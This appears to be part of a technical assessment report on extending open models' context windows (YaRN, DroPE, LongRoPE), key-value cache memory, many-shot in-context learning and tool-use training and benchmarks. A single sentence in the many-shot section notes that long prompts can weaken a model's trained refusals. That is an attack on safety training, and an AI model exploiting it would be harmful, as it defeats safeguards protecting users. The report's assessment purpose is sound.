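With this base, the fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest turns s times more slowly, and the rest fall in between. LLaMA could then read somewhat longer texts without further training. But many slow pairs don't slow down enough and still reach angles not seen in training, so users had to set s higher than the extension they wanted. After fine-tuning, the method did worse than position interpolation.

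Both methods apply the same factor to every prompt, however short. emozilla proposed on Reddit to recompute it from the current length l of the text:

s = max(1, l/L)

This method is called dynamic scaling, and combining it with NTK-aware scaling gives dynamic NTK. It has no effect until the text is longer than the original window, after which performance declines gradually. Software has to store each key before rotating it, because changing s changes the rotation of every earlier token.

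Peng and colleagues say that dynamic NTK works exceptionally well on models with no extra training, but in their own results, LLaMA's perplexity on mathematical texts rose from 4.05 at 2,048 tokens to 5.97 at 4,096 and above 10 at 8,192.

The choice between a fixed and a dynamic scaling factor matters to an assessor, although neither changes the model's weights. A fixed factor alters the model's computation on every prompt, so the developer's test results no longer strictly apply. If the factor is dynamic, the output probabilities stay exactly the same for any prompt that fits the original window.

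bloc97 then posted a correction to NTK-aware scaling, called NTK-by-parts, as a proposed code change on GitHub. It decides how to treat each pair from r = L/λ_d, the number of turns the pair makes within the original window:

θ′_d = (1 − γ) · θ_d/s + γ · θ_d

For Llama models, γ is 0 when r is below 1, 1 when r is above 32, and (r − 1)/31 in between. Fast pairs therefore keep their speed, and pairs that never completed a turn in training slow down by the full factor, so their angles stay within the range covered in training.

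YaRN is NTK-by-parts with one addition, a temperature t in the attention formula. The weight from one token to another becomes proportional to exp(q · k / (t√D)), with

√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1

Peng and colleagues found this formula by trying different temperatures on four sizes of LLaMA and fitting a curve to the best temperatures. Other models may need different constants. An account of the method by the same authors, published by the research group EleutherAI, gives 0.07 instead of 0.1 for Mistral 7B. Software can apply the temperature by lengthening the rotated query and key vectors, so the attention code doesn't need to change.

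### Stretching Llama 2 eightfold

Suppose Llama 2's context window is extended from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, so that s = 8. Pair 0, the fastest, rotates by θ = 1 radian, or 57.3 degrees, from one token to the next. Position interpolation reduces this angle to an eighth, 7.2 degrees. YaRN keeps the original speed because the pair makes r = 652 turns in the original window, far above the threshold of 32.

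Pair 56 rotates slowly, at θ = 10,000^(−112/128) = 0.000316 radians per token. Its wavelength is 19,869 tokens, so in training it never turned more than 74.2 degrees. At position 32,768 it would reach 593.7 degrees, more than one and a half turns. Position interpolation divides this angle by 8, which brings it back to 74.2 degrees. YaRN does the same because r is 0.21, below the threshold of 1.

| Quantity | Unmodified | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
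|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 0: angle between neighbouring tokens | 57.3° | 7.2° | 57.3° | 57.3° |
| Pair 56: angle at position 32,768 (74.2° at most in training) | 593.7° | 74.2° | 93.5° | 74.2° |

With NTK-aware scaling, which raises the base to about 82,700 here, pair 56 rotates 19 degrees beyond its trained range. YaRN leaves the fastest 21 of the 64 pairs unchanged and slows the slowest 18 by the full factor of 8. It slows the 25 in between by intermediate amounts. Pair 32, for instance, turns 3.6 times more slowly than before.

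The temperature formula gives √(1/t) = 1.208, so every attention score is multiplied by 1.208² = 1.46. If one token's score was 2 higher than another's, its weight was e² = 7.4 times as large and is now 18.5 times as large. This sharpening probably helps because a text eight times as long has eight times as many tokens sharing the same total weight.

### How well YaRN worked

Peng and colleagues compared the four scaling methods on the original 7-billion-weight LLaMA, extending its context window 16-fold from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. They measured perplexity on ten long mathematical documents, first without further training and then after 400 training steps. They also tested the trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that fit easily into the original window. The unmodified model scored 35.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

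| Method | Perplexity at 32,768 tokens, untrained | Perplexity at 32,768 tokens, 400 steps | MMLU, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | Over 100 | 3.57 | 25.9% |
| NTK-aware | Over 10 | 8.49 | 27.7% |
| NTK-by-parts | Over 10 | 2.81 | 32.7% |
| YaRN | 3.45 | 2.77 | 30.0% |

The last two rows differ only in temperature, which made a large difference to the untrained model but hardly any after 400 training steps, when NTK-by-parts scored higher on MMLU. Position interpolation at this factor removed nearly all of the model's ability to answer exam questions.

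The main experiment used Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each model for 400 steps on books cut into segments of about 64,000 tokens, using s = 16. They then switched to s = 32 and trained for 200 more steps on segments of the same length. Each step used 64 segments, so the first stage used about 1.7 billion tokens and the two stages together used about 2.5 billion. These totals are 0.08% and 0.13% of the 2 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 2.

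These results are from the paper's February 2026 revision. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short passage, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | Window | Perplexity at 64K | Perplexity at 128K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
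| Llama 2 7B | 4K | – | – | 53.1 | 77.8 | 43.8 | 39.0 |
| with YaRN, s = 16 | 64K | 2.42 | Over 10 | 52.3 | 78.8 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| with YaRN, s = 32 | 128K | 2.45 | 2.37 | 52.1 | 78.4 | 41.7 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4K | – | – | 59.4 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 37.4 |
| with YaRN, s = 16 | 64K | 2.29 | Over 10 | 58.1 | 82.3 | 52.8 | 37.8 |
| with YaRN, s = 32 | 128K | 2.31 | 2.24 | 58.0 | 82.2 | 51.9 | 37.3 |

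The s = 32 models handled 128,000 tokens despite never training on texts longer than 64,000. Peng and colleagues call the losses on short benchmarks minimal, which is fair for most of the results, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost 3.9 points on MMLU. Part of the loss may come from the training text, since old books are very different from the data Meta used.

Low perplexity doesn't prove that a model uses the whole window, because most words can be predicted from the few hundred before them. The s = 32 models also found a hidden five-digit number more than 99% of the time, at every length up to 128,000 tokens. However, *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that extension methods with minimal training fail even a simple search for one fact in a long text. The two results may both be right. In the number test that Chen and colleagues describe, the surrounding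 text repeats a few sentences about grass and sky, so the number is easy to spot.

Training the 7-billion-weight model for 128,000 tokens took 384 hours of A100 time. That would cost about $1,100 at the rate paid in the weekend project that gave gpt-oss-20b image input. Chen and colleagues had needed 640 hours to reach 16,000 tokens with position interpolation. Code Llama, Meta's programming version of Llama 2, used NTK-aware scaling and took 6,400 hours.

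### Longer windows on less hardware

Training on long texts takes a lot of memory, even in a short run. LongLoRA, a method from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and MIT (2023), combines position interpolation with LoRA and a form of attention that needs less computation. During training, it divides the text into groups and lets tokens attend only within their own group. In half of the attention heads, the groups are shifted by half their length so that information can pass between groups. The finished model uses ordinary attention. With one machine of eight A100s, the researchers extended the context window of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to 100,000 tokens and that of the 70-billion-weight version to 32,000.

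Microsoft's LongRoPE (2024) drops the fixed formula and searches for a separate scale factor for each pair. It also leaves the first few tokens unscaled. The researchers fine-tuned models at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, then rescaled them again to reach about 2 million. A follow-up, *LongRoPE2*, responds partly to evidence that the factors from earlier methods, including LongRoPE, often don't extend the context to the intended length.

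Community developers soon released versions of Llama 3 8B with context windows much longer than the original 8,192 tokens. For *Llama 3 8B 64K*, the developer winglian extended the window to 64,000 tokens by training LoRA matrices on 300 million tokens of text. The training texts were no longer than about 8,000 tokens each, but the method, PoSE, skips ahead in the position numbers partway through a text, so a short text can contain positions from anywhere in the longer window.

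Gradient, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, went to 1,048,000 tokens in four stages, raising the base of RoPE each time.

| Window | RoPE base | Training tokens | L40S GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65K | 15.3 million | 63 million | 8 | 202 |
| 262K | 207.1 million | 101 million | 32 | 555 |
| 524K | 1.06 billion | 419 million | 512 | 61 |
| 1,048K | 2.80 billion | 839 million | 512 | 87 |

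The four stages used 1.4 billion tokens in total, under 0.01% of Llama 3's pretraining data, and took about 1,590 GPU-hours. Meta's training of Llama 3 8B took 1.3 million GPU-hours on faster GPUs. Few natural documents are a million tokens long, so Gradient joined shorter texts, as its team explained in an interview with Latent Space. A model can predict most of a joined text without looking back far, so these texts train long-range reading less effectively than real documents of the same length.

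The last two stages needed 512 GPUs because the calculation was too large for any single GPU. Gradient split each text among them with ring attention, in which the GPUs pass their keys and values around so that every token can still attend to all earlier ones. Hugging Face has since published a script that fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on million-token texts using only eight H100s in one machine. It splits the text across the GPUs and moves data that isn't needed immediately to ordinary computer memory, which cuts the memory needed per GPU from 288 GB to 56 GB. Each training step takes a little over six minutes, and the example runs for 12 steps. The script's guide reports no test of the resulting model. This way of splitting the text doesn't work for gpt-oss, because some of its layers let each token attend only to nearby ones.

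### Extension without long training texts

Many users extend the context window without further training. In Hugging Face's library, they can apply YaRN by specifying four settings when they load the model. Doing so lowered Qwen3-4B's loss at the end of the 160,000-token text from 7.3 to 2.8. *Jet-Long* (2026) describes extension without training as the main way people run open-weight models on long inputs.

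Untrained scaling has a serious weakness, though. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) used YaRN to stretch a small model to twice its window and hid facts at different depths in the text. Perplexity stayed flat over the whole length, but the model couldn't find facts that were far from the question. It did about as well as the original model did when given the text with its beginning cut off.

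They argue that no scaling method can avoid this. The slow pairs have to slow down by the full factor, or they reach angles that did not occur in training. But the heads that attend to tokens by meaning rely mostly on those pairs, and changing their speed alters the scores of distant tokens. The heads can adjust only if the model is fine-tuned on long texts.

DroPE removes RoPE from every layer of a pretrained model and then trains the model for a while at its original context length. The model can still infer token order because each token attends only to earlier ones. DroPE waits until after pretraining to remove RoPE because models trained without it from the beginning learn more slowly and end up worse.

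On three long-document tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling, 19.1 with YaRN and 20.0 unmodified. The comparison is lopsided, since the scaled models had no extra training and the DroPE model had 20 billion tokens of it, eight times as much as Peng and colleagues used to reach 128,000 tokens. (Gelberg and colleagues put this at 0.5% of Llama 2's pretraining data, but they assume 4 trillion tokens. With Meta's figure of 2 trillion, it is 1%.)

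*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) provides a fairer test. Its developers continued training on 100 billion tokens of long-text data, once with YaRN and once with DroPE. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests for long texts, the DroPE version scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and the YaRN version scored 76.9. The developers think part of the gain arose because some of the model's layers process tokens one after another and so record their order without RoPE. A model like Llama, with attention in every layer, might benefit less from DroPE.

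*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examined models that use RoPE in layers with short-range attention and omit it in layers that attend to the whole text. These models relied more on meaning than on position to find information, which helped in some retrieval tasks and hurt in others.

Other recent work keeps RoPE and tries to scale it better:

- *Jet-Long* leaves nearby tokens at their original positions and rescales only distant ones, by a factor that depends on the current length. Without training, it stretched three Qwen3 models to 128,000 tokens and beat the best rival on RULER by 2.0 to 4.8 points. Reading the prompt was 12% to 17% slower than with standard fast attention code.
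- *AdaRoPE* (2026) trains only the rotation speeds and scale factors and keeps the backbone frozen. As few as 100 sample texts were enough to do significantly better than YaRN on long-context tasks, in experiments that took Llama 3 8B and a smaller model from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.
- *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) uses distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. The student gained long-context ability without any long training texts.

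### The memory a long window needs

A model that can read a million tokens is only useful to someone with the memory to run it. During generation, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × D × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and D = 128. With two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. The weights take up another 16 GB, whatever the length of the text.

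| Tokens | Key-value cache | Cache and weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4K (4,096) | 0.5 GB | 17 GB |
| 128K (131,072) | 17 GB | 33 GB |
| 1M (1,048,576) | 137 GB | 153 GB |

A gaming card with 24 GB can hold at most about 60,000 tokens. One 80 GB data-centre GPU can handle 128,000 tokens. The full window of Gradient's version needs at least two such GPUs, and in practice more, because the calculation also takes up memory. Storing the cache with one byte per number would halve its size but could reduce accuracy.

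Llama 2 7B's cache is four times as large because each of its 32 heads has its own keys and values. A 128,000-token text takes 69 GB, so the YaRN version barely runs on an 80 GB GPU even with compressed weights. Each simultaneous user needs a separate cache. Long prompts also take much more time to process, since a million tokens require about 16,000 times as many attention comparisons as Llama 3's original limit of 8,192.

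## Learning from hundreds of examples in an extended context window

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. For example, to sort customer messages by topic, someone can write out a few messages, each followed by its topic, then add a new message and let the model continue the text. The model's weights do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the technique well known in 2020. Its context window held 2,048 tokens, which is probably why its developers tried only 10 to 100 examples per task, according to *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024).

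Every example takes up part of the window, so the most that fit is the window length divided by the example length, rounded down. For examples of 200 tokens:

| Window | Calculation | Examples that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 4,096 / 200 | 20 |
| 32K | 32,768 / 200 | 163 |
| 128K | 131,072 / 200 | 655 |

The new question and its answer also take up about as much room as one example. Researchers call prompts with a handful of examples few-shot and prompts with hundreds or thousands many-shot. Extending a model's window from 4K to 128K tokens makes room for many-shot prompts instead of only few-shot ones.

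### Llama 2 with extended windows

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a longer context window helps by comparing three versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2: Meta's original with its 4K window, one that Together AI had fine-tuned for 32K, and one that Yao Fu and colleagues had fine-tuned for 80K.

Five of the datasets ask the model to choose a label for a short text. TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, with 6 broad labels or 50 fine ones. NLU contains requests to a conversational assistant, Banking-77 contains bank customers' queries, and Clinic-150 contains requests from ten subject areas. Examples average 21 to 27 tokens, so the original window held 100 to 162 of them, the 32K window 838 to 1,309, and the 80K window up to 2,000. The researchers used 250 test questions per dataset, averaged the results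 over ten random shuffles of the examples, and restricted the output to valid labels.

The table gives each version's best accuracy with randomly chosen examples. The last column gives the number of examples at which the 80K version reached 95% of its best score.

| Dataset | Labels | 4K | 32K | 80K | Examples for 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 75.6% | 77.2% | 500 |
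| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 82.4% | 88.1% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% | 1,000 |

The original model averages 67.6% over the five datasets, and the 80K version averages 86.4%. For the 80K version, going from 10 examples to 1,000 added 36.8 points on average and 50.8 at most. The three versions performed about equally well on the same short prompts, so the extra training that extended the window is not the main cause of the improvement.

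Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, which happened later for datasets with more labels. A random set of 100 examples is likely to leave out some of Clinic-150's 151 labels. Adding examples almost never lowered accuracy. On a sixth dataset, for summarising text-message conversations, scores improved up to at least 250 examples, but only slightly.

Searching for relevant examples can largely make up for a shorter context window. For each test question, the researchers used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, to pick the most similar examples from the whole training set. With those in its 4K window, the original Llama 2 averaged 88.1%, slightly more than the 80K version achieved with random examples. The advantage of search over random selection shrinks as the prompt grows. On Banking-77, it fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 points with 1,500. A fixed set of random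 examples is also simpler to run, since the software can reuse one key-value cache for every question.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern on 18 datasets. Once the context window was long enough, elaborate ways of choosing examples did not significantly improve on random choice.

### Shuffling and grouping the examples

The order of the examples can change a model's answers. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the same examples and measured the share of predictions that changed. That share was less than half as large with 1,000 examples in the prompt as with 10.

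Sorting 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label was far more damaging, lowering the 32K version's accuracy by 25.7 points. The researchers conclude that each example needs neighbours with different labels, and that this comparison between labels works only over short distances.

Another experiment tested whether the model combines all the examples into a general rule. The researchers divided 500 Banking-77 examples into blocks of 50 and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the very first block. The test question could still attend to all 500 examples. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 80.0% under normal attention, so processing all the examples together helped only slightly. The researchers think the model mostly looks up relevant examples when it answers, as the search program does, and that a longer window gives it more examples to look through.

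### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A thousand labelled examples are also enough to fine-tune a model. Bertsch and colleagues trained the original Llama 2 on the same datasets, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They kept the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions, which favours fine-tuning.

- With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA.
- On most datasets, LoRA never overtook the long prompts, even with more examples than a prompt could hold.
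- Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but it needed far more examples than fit in the window.
- On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting at an equal number of examples.

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute up front but little for each answer afterwards, while a long prompt needs no training but slows down every answer. A thousand Banking-77 examples come to about 27,000 tokens, whose keys and values take up roughly 14 GB in Llama 2 7B, as much as the model's weights. The researchers suggest that an operator who mainly wants to limit the compute used per answer may do better to fine-tune on 4,096 examples than to prompt with 1,000.

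### Closed models with long windows

Google's Gemini 1.5 had a long context window from the start. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave it prompts with more than 1,000 text examples. According to Bertsch and colleagues, it did better with these than with few-shot prompts in both classification and text generation.

Jiang and colleagues did the same with images, using up to almost 2,000 examples. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 14 datasets. On the ten classification datasets, each model gained 17 points on average over a prompt with no examples. These gains are measured at the number of examples that turned out best, which inflates them a little.

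| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | Gemini, best | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 36.2% | 74.2% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| Eye diseases (FIVES) | 25.8% | 55.0% | 31.7% | 37.5% |
| Skin diseases (HAM10000) | 33.3% | 56.5% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
| Whether a drug binds to its target (DrugOOD) | 48.0% | 55.5% | 50.0% | 55.0% |

Gemini was still improving at the largest number of examples on 8 of the 14 datasets. On the other six, it peaked earlier, and the longest prompts did about as well or slightly worse. The clearest failure was the drug-binding task, where Gemini peaked at 40 examples. The task has two possible answers, so 55.5% on 200 test images is close enough to 50% that it could be chance. GPT-4o was less steady. On many datasets, a few examples made it much worse, and it recovered only as the researchers added more.

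They also tried two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion weights and InternLM-XComposer2.5. Neither benefited from examples.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Some larger open models can use image examples. *MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) filled a 128K window with about 500 labelled photographs of cars, food, places or species. It used numbers as labels instead of class names, so a model could not rely on already knowing the names. With 50 classes, guessing would score 2%.

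| Model | Weights | Accuracy at 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Open | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Open | 41.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Open | 2.0% |

Qwen2-VL-72B did this well although its developers had trained it on images and text with a window of only 32K.

Researchers still dispute whether such models learn from the pictures. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains came mainly from the text and format of the prompt, or from shortcuts such as copying an answer or choosing the most common one. The best scores in the table cannot come from those shortcuts, because the labels are arbitrary numbers and every class has the same number of examples. A model could still get those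 scores by finding the most similar photograph and repeating its label.

Worked solutions are a harder test, because a model has to follow a method. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave open models up to 128 solved problems, using the RoPE scaling settings that came with each model. A solved geometry problem can be about 800 tokens long, 30 times the length of a Banking-77 example, so 128 of them take up around 100,000 tokens.

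Models without training in step-by-step reasoning, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, often got worse as the number of example solutions grew, while reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per answer. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, the opposite of what Bertsch and colleagues had found with labeled examples. Choosing the examples most similar to the problem being solved made results worse, probably because two problems can look alike but need different methods.

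Chung and colleagues argue that the reasoning models learn the methods shown to them. To test this, they replaced every worked solution with the same irrelevant one but kept the questions and final answers. With 128 examples, Qwen3-14B lost 2.5 points and Qwen3-8B lost 1.3. This is weaker support than they suggest, because Qwen3-8B had gained 9.4 points between 16 and 128 examples and kept 8.1 of them without the original solutions.

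Builders can also train a model to learn better from examples. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied LoRA to Qwen2.5-7B using about 3 million artificial data sources. For each one, a program made up random cause-and-effect rules and generated a table from them, and the model had to predict missing labels from the labelled rows. At first, the training used only predictions that a random forest, a standard statistical method, also got right.

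On real tables from fields such as finance and biology, accuracy then rose steadily from 8 examples to 1,024. With up to 512 examples, it stayed within about 2% of a random forest's, and with many examples the model beat GPT-5-mini by roughly 15% on average. The model still scored 75.4% on MMLU. Training used prompts of at most 32,000 tokens, but the ability carried over to prompts of 131,000.

General models still have difficulty finding a rule in a large amount of data. *LEAPS* (2026) tests whether models can learn patterns from many observations and track something that changes repeatedly. With 128K tokens of input, strong open-weight models scored above 90% on recall but about the same as simple baselines, or worse, on these two skills. With 512K tokens, many closed models barely beat the baselines at pattern learning.

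### A new ability or a cheaper route

For sorting text into categories, a long prompt is mostly an easier way to get what fine-tuning already offered. The accuracies are similar, though full fine-tuning is still more accurate when there is plenty of data. A search program can also achieve much the same in a short window. The block experiment and *LEAPS* both suggest that models are better at looking up examples than at working out something new from them. MachineLearningLM comes closer to a new ability, but this required changing the model's weights.

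Prompting with many examples matters to an assessor because more people can do it than can fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning requires someone to choose a learning rate and other settings, watch for failed runs and find hardware with enough memory for training. A many-example prompt requires only a text file of examples and access to a model with a long context window. Like most software retrofits, this kind of prompting does not appear in counts of derivative models.

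Collecting the examples becomes the main obstacle. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* found that some datasets were too small to fill the window, and that adding synthetic examples raised performance by 5%. Chung and colleagues got better results with solutions the model wrote itself than with those supplied in the datasets, even when some of the model's answers were wrong. Neither method helps much if the model cannot do the task at all. Bertsch and colleagues mention a dataset, Discovery, on which accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many examples the prompt contained.

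Long prompts can also weaken a model's trained refusals. Even for harmless tasks, testing only with short prompts can greatly underestimate a model with an extended window. On Banking-77, short prompts would put Llama 2's accuracy at 56%, while the 80K version reaches 88% with long prompts. Testers can avoid this error with little effort by filling the window with examples, which takes no more skill than users need to do the same.

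## Adding tool use

A prompt can give a model tools as well as examples. Some builders add tools through the prompt and scaffold alone, while others also train the model to make better tool calls.

### The loop of a tool call

The scaffold first puts a description of each tool into the prompt. A currency tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_exchange_rate",
  "description": "Returns today's exchange rate between two currencies.",
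  "parameters": {
    "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. EUR"},
    "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. JPY"}
  }
}
```

If a user asks what 50 euros are worth in yen, the model should output a call in the agreed format:

```json
[{"name": "get_exchange_rate", "arguments": {"from": "EUR", "to": "JPY"}}]
```

The model produces only this text. The scaffold reads it, contacts the currency service, adds the result (such as `{"rate": 180}`) to the prompt, and runs the model again. The model can then make another call or give its answer, 9,000 yen. An agent repeats this loop many times.

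If the user asks for a restaurant booking instead, the currency tool is no help, and the right output is an empty list:

```json
[]
```

Calling the currency tool here would be a mistake, even in perfect JSON. Test designers call the ability to hold back irrelevance detection.

### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures

Most projects report results on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), maintained by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) explains how the benchmark can grade a call without running it. A program parses the call and compares the function name and arguments with the accepted answers, so the test can cover thousands of functions.

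The leaderboard's first version, from early 2024, tested single requests. Some items gave the model one function, some gave it several to choose from, and "parallel" items needed several calls in one reply. Version 2 (August 2024) added "live" items, with functions and requests contributed by companies and users. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations a month later. In these, calls change a simulated system, such as a set of files, and the grader checks after each turn whether the system is in the right state. In July 2025, Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, announced version 4, which adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format changes.

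The overall score now depends mostly on the longer tasks. According to EvalScope, a testing toolkit, web search and memory together count for 40% and multi-turn conversations for 30%. Live single calls, the older single calls and irrelevance detection count for 10% each. A model with perfect scores on those three parts and zero on the rest would score 30% overall, so totals from different versions are not comparable.

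### Tools without training

The simplest method is to describe the tools and the output format in the prompt. ReAct (Yao et al., 2022) also has the model write out its reasoning before each tool call and read the result before reasoning again. Many scaffolds still follow this pattern.

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls. At each step, the software works out which tokens the format allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model can still choose the wrong tool or the wrong arguments. Forcing it to make a call can also do harm when no tool fits the request. *xLAM* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces BFCL results in which Mistral Large scored 0.34% on irrelevance detection in a mode that requires a call every time.

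Strict formats may weaken reasoning too. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on ToolQuery, a set of 60 tasks about weather, films and academic papers. Its success rate fell from 63.3% to 36.6% when it had to follow their structured format.

The Model Context Protocol saves developers from writing a new connection for every tool. A tool's provider runs a server that lists the tool's functions, and any compatible scaffold can fetch the list, put it in the prompt and pass the model's calls to the server. In sample code from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, about a dozen lines of configuration give a model a clock, a web page reader and a code interpreter.

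Prompting works well if the underlying model is strong. Meta reported no tool training for Llama 3, yet the 70-billion-weight version scored 81.6% on BFCL's second version with the tools described in its prompt, compared with 85.8% for the best GPT-4 version. Llama 3 was weak at recognizing when not to call a tool, scoring 50.5% on irrelevance detection. Its 70-billion-weight chat model completed 36.7% of the ToolQuery tasks, while Llama 2's completed none.

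Training did not always beat prompting. Nous Research fine-tuned Llama 3 70B into Hermes 2 Pro, partly for function calling. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model scored 74.8% on the same leaderboard, 7 points below the prompted Llama 3. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models also differ in their general chat training.

### Sending images to a second model

A text-only model can use another model as a tool. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen-MM-Plugins, a set of add-ons for agent scaffolds. Some of the add-ons send an image to a separate vision model and return text. In *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash*, Morishige (2026) tested them with a backbone model that rejects any request containing an image.

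Some of the tools only resize an image and pass it to the main model, so they were no use here. The tools that worked answer a question about an image, extract its text or give an object's coordinates. Morishige ran them on a desktop machine using NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model with 30 billion weights. The model took one to two seconds per question with reasoning turned off.

Morishige then asked V4 Flash to fix a web page on which a button stuck out of its box. V4 Flash took a screenshot with a script, used the vision model to check whether the button overflowed, and corrected the faulty line of code. It treated the vision model's answer about the second screenshot as unreliable, so it requested coordinates and compared them. The button ended at 639 and the box at 655, which confirmed the fix. Morishige had not told it to check this way.

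Delegation needs no training of the backbone, and the coordinates come from a model whose developer trained it on images. The connector that a480 trained for the same backbone is weak at locating things on a screen. With delegation, however, the main model receives only the information it requests. When Morishige gave a photograph of two construction workers directly to a model that accepts images, its output included details that the question-answering tool had left out, such as the reflective strips on a vest and the fact that the workers' hands and feet were hidden.

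The range of add-ons is growing. In September 2026, Qwen (2026) added a plugin that lets any model operate cameras, lamps and laboratory equipment.

### Training on examples of tool calls

Ordinary text contains few tool calls, so most projects use language models to generate training examples. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, needed only a handful of handwritten examples for each tool, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. Their model inserted possible calls into existing text, and software ran them. The researchers kept a call if its result made the following words easier to predict:

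L(without result) − L(with result) ≥ τ

L is the loss on the following tokens, and τ is a threshold. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls. The fine-tuned model often performed as well as much larger models.

Two other projects from 2023 worked with large collections of real functions. Gorilla fine-tuned LLaMA to write calls to machine-learning libraries from their documentation. ToolLLM collected more than 16,000 web services and used ChatGPT to write requests and find sequences of calls that fulfilled them. In March 2024, Willison (2024) noted that a later Gorilla model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which the Gorilla team runs.

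Later projects put more work into checking the data. For xLAM, Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce generated 60,000 examples from 3,673 of the services in ToolLLM's collection. They checked that each call had the right format, ran without errors and matched the request. They also shuffled the order of the tools and used 15 output formats to keep the model from memorising one layout. General instructions made up 20% to 30% of the training mix. Training took 6 to 40 hours, and the largest model reached first place on the second version of BFCL with 87.3%.

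Lin and colleagues found that models trained this way rely too much on function and parameter names. When they replaced the names in a test with random strings and kept the descriptions, a small xLAM model did much worse. They randomised the names when training their own model, Hammer, so that it had to read the descriptions. They also noticed that training on function calls made models worse at recognising when not to make one, so they added 7,500 examples in which the right function was missing and the correct answer was an empty list.

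On a group of other function-calling tests, the 7-billion-weight Hammer averaged 76.2 for choosing the right function and arguments, while the Qwen2 chat model of the same size averaged 59.8. Among models with 4 billion weights, Hammer averaged 71.4 and the chat model averaged 42.3.

A backbone may need very few examples if its developer has already trained it to use tools. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers had trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. This training had cut its accuracy on BFCL's older single calls from 89.4% to 4.6%. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of searching a library of theorems raised it to 83.8%, although those examples used a different format and were unrelated to BFCL's functions. Fine-tuning on 18,000 examples gave 80.2%. The researchers conclude that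 the mathematics training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. If a specialised model cannot call tools, an assessor should therefore not assume that this would be hard to change.

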